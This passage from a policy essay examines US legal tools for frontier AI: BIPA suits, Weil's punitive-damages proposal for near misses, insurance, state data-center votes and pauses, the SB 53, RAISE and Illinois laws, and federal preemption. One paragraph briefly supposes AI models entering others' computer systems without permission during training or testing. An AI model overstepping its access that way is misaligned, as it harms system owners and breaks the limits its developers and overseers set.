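Suits over training data can also fail because of where the developer did the work. To help make recognition software fairer, IBM published about a million face images from the photo site Flickr, with measurements of each face. Two Illinois men whose pictures were included sued Microsoft and Amazon for obtaining copies. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies because too little of what they had done took place in Illinois. A developer that trains a model in another state would presumably make the same argument, and the families suing Meta over its use of children's photos may have to answer it.

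BIPA can therefore restrain some of what AI developers do with faces and voices, but it does not cover text, which makes up most of a language model's training data.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a much larger role for lawsuits. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts could make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. The argument runs roughly as follows:

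1. A developer gets the profit from a powerful model, but other people bear most of the risk.
2. Negligence law does not correct this, because a victim has to identify some reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Nobody may know of one that would have worked.
3. Courts should therefore hold developers strictly liable for harm from dangerous AI systems, so that they pay even if they were careful. The law already does this for activities such as blasting with explosives.
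4. Some harms would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, so the threat of paying for them is partly empty.
5. Smaller accidents sometimes reveal the same failures that could cause the large ones.
6. When such an accident happens, a court should add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.
7. A developer that expects this will spend as much on safety as the full risk justifies.

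The fourth premise is an old problem in the economics of law. Steven Shavell described it in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do has too little reason to be careful, since they can't lose what they don't have. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of harm:

$10 trillion × 1/10,000 = $1 billion of expected harm

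$500 billion × 1/10,000 = $50 million of expected payments

Removing this risk would be worth up to $1 billion, but the developer's own losses give it reason to spend only $50 million. Clearview's inability to pay BIPA's fixed damages was a smaller example of the same problem.

Shavell also found that negligence can sometimes work better than strict liability here. A company that is liable only when careless can avoid liability altogether by taking reasonable care, which may be worth doing even if its assets fall somewhat short of the harm. Under strict liability, it would remain liable even if it took reasonable care. Strict liability is therefore not automatically the tougher rule, although Weil's objection that nobody may know what reasonable care is still applies to negligence.

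Weil's punitive damages are meant to collect the missing money in advance. In a simplified version, the damages in each smaller case would be

D = p × (H − A) ÷ n

where p is the chance of the catastrophe, H is the harm it would do, A is what the developer can pay, and n is the number of smaller accidents a court would expect. With the figures above and five expected accidents,

D = 1/10,000 × ($10 trillion − $500 billion) ÷ 5 = $190 million

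If the developer paid this five times, it would have paid for the whole of the risk that its assets didn't cover.

### Whether courts could do it

The result depends almost entirely on p, and experts disagree about p by far more than a factor of ten. Each accident would cost the developer an extra $1.9 million if p is one in a million, and an extra $19 billion if p is one in a hundred. Juries can use records of other careers to estimate the value of a lost career, but they have no comparable records for estimating p.

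The Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the victim's actual damages would be acceptable. If the victim of a smaller accident had lost $2 million, a ninefold award would be $18 million, less than a tenth of the $190 million in the example. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, whereas Weil would allow them without either. A legislature could change the conduct requirement, and it might loosen the limit on size, by writing the purpose of the damages into a statute.

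To sue in federal court, a person must also have suffered an actual injury. Goldberg and Hansen, in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, cite a Supreme Court example in which a woman drives home near a reckless driver and arrives safely, which is "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". Weil's near misses differ somewhat, because in his cases somebody was hurt and many more people might have been. But no one could sue in federal court over a warning sign that injured nobody, such as a dangerous result in a laboratory test.

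Plaintiffs would also have to prove who caused the harm. If a terrorist used several AI models, some textbooks and a rented laboratory to make a pathogen, it might be impossible to show that the terrorist would have failed without a particular model. Strict liability doesn't help, because it removes only the need to prove carelessness.

Lawsuits can influence developers before a court rules, despite the common objection that courts act only after the harm. Anthropic, for example, switched from pirated to purchased books because of what a court might do later. The objection has more force for a catastrophe, because the expected lawsuit might never take place. The developer could be bankrupt, or there might be no functioning courts. Weil's method therefore depends on smaller accidents coming first, and plaintiffs would collect nothing under it if the first serious failure were also the worst.

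Compulsory insurance would help with some of this. An insurer would charge a premium before any accident, and it could demand tests or refuse to cover a developer it considered reckless. Weil suggests requiring more cover as models become more dangerous. The United States similarly requires nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, to contribute to a shared fund.

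The nuclear scheme also shows the limits of this idea. It provides about $16 billion in all, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage beyond that. No insurance market could cover $10 trillion. An insurer with limited liability, like the developer, can't lose more than it owns. It also has almost no past accidents from which to calculate a premium. Insurance would probably be most useful for the middle range, such as a cyberattack that cost a few billion dollars.

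### The bills, and the case against them

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue a developer for defective design or failure to warn. A developer could not use its terms of service to avoid this liability. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It would mainly help people like the Raines by sparing them the argument over whether a chatbot is a product.

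A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which did not pass that year, was closer to Weil's proposal. It would have made developers strictly liable when a model injured someone other than its user by doing something that would be wrongful if a person did it. California did create a new right to sue in October 2025, in a law that requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. Someone injured by a violation can recover $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is more. The sum resembles BIPA's, but the right is much weaker because plaintiffs must prove an injury. California's and New York's laws on frontier models leave enforcement of their safety rules to state officials.

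Writing in 2025 for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Goldberg and Hansen argued against letting people sue without an injury. Both work for Shook Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies. They accept that injured people should be able to sue under existing law. Their main cautionary example is BIPA. They argue that lawyers look for technical violations, multiply them by thousands of people and pressure companies to settle. They want attorneys general to enforce any AI rules instead, because an official can investigate first and let an honest company fix its mistake. California's attorney general reported that three-quarters of the companies he notified of privacy violations had come into compliance.

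Some of their figures need care. They count 9 BIPA cases in the year before *Rosenbach* and 134 in the year after. The rise was real, but the count must omit many cases, since Hartzog cites more than 300 by June 2019. They also contrast an average of $506 for each plaintiff in BIPA class actions with $11.5 million for the lawyers, which compares one person's payment with the fee for a whole case. The same method would make the fees in *Bartz* look scandalous, because it would compare about $3,000 a book with the $101 million reported in Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. The lawyers' share of that settlement was under 7%.

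The argument about investigation is stronger. When an AI system causes harm, the fault may lie with the developer, the business that deployed it or the user, and a private lawyer has a reason to sue whoever has the most money. A fixed penalty would make little sense if nobody yet knew who was responsible. But letting a company correct its mistakes works only for mistakes it can correct, and does little good if the mistake was releasing a model that helps people make weapons. A legislature can also limit bad lawsuits without relying on attorneys general, by writing a narrow duty and capping the damages, as Illinois eventually did.

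### What a BIPA for frontier AI might look like

BIPA works because the duty is easy to check, the sum is fixed and the victim is obvious. A state could try to copy all of this for frontier AI developers:

- **Duty:** Before customers get access to a new frontier model, the developer must publish an outside assessor's signed statement that it ran every test its safety framework requires.
- **Sum:** $1,000 per person for a release without the statement, with no proof of loss.
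- **Class:** Every resident of the state who had a paid account with the developer on the release date.

A developer with a million subscribers in the state would owe $1 billion if it omitted the statement, and a lawyer could quickly prove the violation. Most developers would surely comply, just as most employers could meet BIPA's requirements with a consent form.

The law would share BIPA's weakness. The developer writes the safety framework, so the law would give it a reason to promise fewer tests. The legislature could list the tests instead, but Anthropic's experience with biological risks suggests that some of them would be out of date or inconclusive within a year. Subscribers who had lost nothing would probably have to sue in state court. The duty would begin only at release, so it would not apply to a model that the developer used internally to speed up its own research, or to one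 that somebody stole. A foreign company that gave its model away might have no subscribers in the state to sue it.

A state could also address some of what happens before release by prohibiting a developer's model from entering anyone's computer system without permission during training or testing. The developer would have to pay the system's owner $1 million for each unauthorized entry. As under BIPA, there would be an identifiable victim, in this case an organization. A company in Hugging Face's position in July 2026 might have qualified. The federal computer hacking law already allows some private suits, but it generally requires intentional access, and a developer can say that it never intended its model to enter the system.

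This version would come closer to Weil's idea of charging developers for warning signs, without asking a jury to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Its main drawback is that developers now disclose many of these incidents themselves, and a $1 million bill would give them a reason to stop. The legislature could reduce the sum sharply for a developer that told the owner within three days. This version would still not cover a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because no computer owner would have a claim and the people at risk would not yet know they were at risk.

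## Local and state limits on AI, and federal override

A state that fined developers for skipping safety tests would be regulating models that may have been trained elsewhere. Cities and states still have some influence over such models because they control land and many of the permits a data center needs, and they decide what their own schools, offices and police forces use. States can also set conditions on companies that do business with their residents. Congress could take away much of this power through preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides a lower one's laws. The House of Representatives voted to do so in 2025.

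### The data center votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Overall, 77% of voters rejected data center development, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

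The measures differed a good deal in legal force. Of Ohio's 21 measures, five banned data centers outright, in communities including Piqua and Urbana, and four banned only those using more than 25 megawatts of power (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters opposed data centers for AI, but the vote was advisory (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*), so the city council could still approve one. Mahoney's statement that voters everywhere but Harwood banned construction or halted planned projects is therefore too strong.

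A 25-megawatt limit would rule out the largest training runs but perhaps not all of them. If each AI chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, such a site could run

25,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 17,000 chips

Barnett estimated that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000. The larger number would need about 150 megawatts.

The campaigns were mostly about the data centers themselves. An organizer in Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door. Trapnell lists worries about water, noise, land and the power grid. Some voters presumably dislike AI as well, but a company could answer most of these complaints by paying for its own electricity and using less water, without limiting the AI it trains there.

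### Statewide pauses

New York imposed the first statewide pause on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until an environmental review is complete. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley, *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting*, 2026).

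DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that the order does not affect local permits or applications that DEC had already judged complete. The order also exempts sites used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care, including the state's own AI research consortium, so New York was evidently not trying to stop AI research.

A stricter bill was on its way to Hochul in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). According to DLA Piper, the bill counts any site with a peak demand of one megawatt or more as a data center, but certain renewable energy and labor rules would start at five megawatts. Certain data centers of 20 megawatts or more would have to pay for programs in their host communities. The bill would also require public hearings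 on projects, but developers that met these conditions could build.

Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, achieved much the same thing in stages. Her office said that the state lacked the authority to impose a statewide moratorium and that she supported local ones. She also barred state agencies until July 2027 from approving new requests to use public land for data centers (Oregon Governor's Office, *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*). Local officials doubted that her efforts would slow construction in eastern Oregon, where Amazon is a major builder (Sierra, 2026, *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*).

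A month later, in October, Kotek told environmental regulators to stop issuing air and water permits for new or expanding data centers until July. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reports that this would effectively pause most data center development, including on private land. Amazon said Oregon could lose thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in investment as a result.

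Other states have been slower. By July, 14 legislatures had considered bills to restrict new data centers, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Maine's legislature approved a statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it. Local pauses have spread much further. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that in most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause construction.

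### Do the projects stop or move?

Amazon dropped plans for four data centers in Northern Virginia after local opposition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*. In the same region, the developer QTS gave up in July 2026 on the Digital Gateway, a complex of 22 million square feet, after a state court voided the rezonings it needed. The legal question was whether the county had given the public proper notice, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). Opponents therefore stopped one of the largest data center projects ever proposed by using a public notice rule that has nothing to do with AI.

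It is much harder to tell whether these defeats reduced the total amount of computing. Zafar (2026), in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*, gives a large figure for a single quarter, but a stalled project may restart, or its developer may build elsewhere. Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, argues that data centers have so far gone wherever people cannot refuse them. Proving this would require tracing rejected projects to the sites that replaced them.

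Developers could easily move training elsewhere, at least in principle, because a training run doesn't have to be near its users. The votes also don't affect existing data centers, and Ohio already has more than 200 in operation.

A delay can still cost something. Suppose a developer plans to open ten equal sites at the start of a year, and local opposition holds up two of them for six months:

2/10 × 6/12 = 10% of that year's new computing

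Even on the slower of the estimates Barnett cites, the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, more efficient training would make up for a 10% loss of computing in about five weeks. Local refusals would have to be far more widespread, or last much longer, to slow frontier AI noticeably.

Statewide pauses have more potential than local ones because they remove many sites at once. In May 2026, data centers requesting nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to New York's grid. That is enough for about 80 sites of 150 megawatts, although companies often request more connections than they will use. If many large states followed New York, developers might run short of places with enough power. They could then look for sites abroad. These pauses would also hold up hospitals' cloud services and everything else that runs in large data centers.

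### AI in public schools

A city can stop using a product itself without anyone's permission. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced limits on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

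Both districts had blocked ChatGPT on school networks before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York a few weeks later, though New York reversed its decision in May 2023. A district can block a website on its own laptops and count the attempts to reach it, but it can't see what a student does on a phone at home. If the attempts fall, students may have stopped using AI or switched devices, much as Austin's police could get face searches from a suburb. The 2026 limits are also too new for good evidence on compliance.

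It is also unclear how much students gain or lose. A Stanford review, which Education Week described that November, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them. But neither use helped consistently, and a complete ban stops both.

The limits can hardly affect the developers. The two districts teach roughly 1.3 million students, and the limits don't cover all of them. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even if every student in both districts had been using it and stopped, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.2% of those users.

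A state might achieve more as a customer. For example, it could buy AI only from developers that had passed an outside audit. A developer that wanted the contract would then have to undergo an audit of a model it also sold to everyone else. But this works only if the contract is worth more than the audit costs, and a developer with a large private business can do without one state's contract.

### Three state laws on frontier developers

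California, New York and Illinois have gone further and put duties on the developers themselves. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
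| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to New York's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

These laws mostly require disclosure, and none limits how capable a model may be. But California's law makes a developer's published framework binding while it is in effect, so the state can fine a company that violates its own framework. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, which a city ordinance on police purchases could not have required.

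A company that fears a fine under SB 53 can promise less, since the law lets it change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause about eight weeks after the law took effect, though it gave reasons other than fear of a fine. Illinois's audits would help with part of this problem, since an auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, but they are less useful if the company promised very little.

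In California, only the attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. In New York, only the state can seek fines, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Members of the public cannot sue under either law when a developer breaks a safety rule. Employees in California can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger, which is the closest either law comes to BIPA's private right to sue.

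A fine of $1 million is tiny for these companies. Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026:

$11.5 billion ÷ 91 days ÷ 1,440 minutes ≈ $88,000 a minute

It therefore took in the maximum California fine about every 11 minutes. The publicity from an official finding would probably hurt more.

SB 53 also preempts some local law by prohibiting California's cities and counties from adopting rules specifically about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but it can't adopt such rules for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters there.

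### When one state sets the rule for everyone

A single state can change what a company does across the country if complying everywhere is cheaper than treating that state separately. SB 53 is a good example, because a framework published for Californians is available to everybody, and a test run on a model before its release covers every copy. Suppose that obeying the law costs a developer $20 million a year, and that the developer earns $20 billion in the United States. California has about 12% of the population, so leaving the state might cost

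$20 billion × 12% = $2.4 billion a year

Almost any company would comply. Leaving might not even free a developer from the law if it kept its offices and researchers in California.

A company is more likely to withdraw a feature from a state when liability grows with the number of users and the feature is easy to remove. Suppose a doorbell's face recognition earns its maker $5 a year from each Illinois household, and each household brings a 1% chance of a $1,000 payout. The expected cost is $10 per household, so the company switches the feature off there, as Ring and Google did. A company will also withdraw a product if a state bans the product's whole purpose. After Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, the maker of the therapy app Ash blocked users there.

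This suggests that a light duty on the whole company can become a national standard but changes little, while a heavy penalty on one feature is more likely to lead the company to withdraw that feature from the state. A state that wanted to impose strict rules on frontier models would need a market large enough that developers wouldn't leave. California has one, but most states don't. None of this works well on a foreign company with few customers in the state.

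Companies in other industries have argued that a large state shouldn't be able to pass laws that change what companies do in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. The ruling makes it harder to argue that a state AI law is unconstitutional merely because it has this effect, though Congress can still override such a law.

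### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states and their cities from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The provision covered AI systems so broadly that it might have applied to local bans on facial recognition. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried and failed to add a similar provision to a defense bill that autumn.

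President Donald Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that created a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. It also told officials to draft a preemption law for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. The order thus left two of the powers described above largely alone and targeted the one that reaches developers most directly.

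An executive order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested each of the administration's preemption efforts and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. That argument is well supported for the president, but an agency can sometimes override state law if Congress has given it the power to regulate the subject. No statute clearly gives an agency that power over frontier models. The administration can still sue, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes the court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case.

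In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In return, the largest developers would undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

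That headline may overstate what the draft would do. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as preempting state laws related to AI development. This would put the three laws on frontier developers at risk, but probably not a school's rules for its students or a town's zoning.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law. California's statute was in force, and New York had opened registration for the developers its law will cover. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the different state laws to remain after the Democrats' midterm gains, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

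### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption want a single national market. A developer that has a serious incident must report it within 15 days in California and, from January, within 72 hours in New York. It can satisfy both laws by meeting the shorter deadline, so complying with both is not much of a burden. Fifty state laws with different definitions of an incident would be worse, especially if two of them required contradictory things. The usual worry that regulation will burden small companies is weak here, because most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

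State laws with national effects are also open to a fair objection about democracy. If California can set the rule for the whole country, people in Texas live under a law that nobody they elected voted for. The objection applies to lax rules too. If Congress blocks state laws without replacing them, Californians also have to live with that decision, but they elect some of the people who make it.

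Competition with China is the argument the administration has pressed hardest. It would be a strong argument against a state order to stop training, but it is much weaker against a duty to publish a framework and report incidents, which takes a large developer very little time. State limits on data centers could slow American companies more, yet the president's order told officials to leave most of those limits alone.

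Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. The record on facial recognition supports them, since bills to limit federal use of it failed repeatedly after 2020 while several states passed laws. States can also correct their mistakes, as Illinois did when it limited damages under BIPA. If a federal freeze on state laws took effect and Congress then passed nothing, there would be no rules until the freeze ended.

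The merits of a federal override depend largely on what Congress offers in exchange. The 2025 proposal would have removed state rules for ten years without replacing them with federal safety rules for frontier developers. The 2026 draft would have required audits nationwide twice a year, more often than Illinois will. Someone who mainly wants frontier developers to face outside checks could reasonably prefer that to three state laws with small fines. But a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and a state that found the federal audits inadequate would have had to wait three years to require anything stricter.
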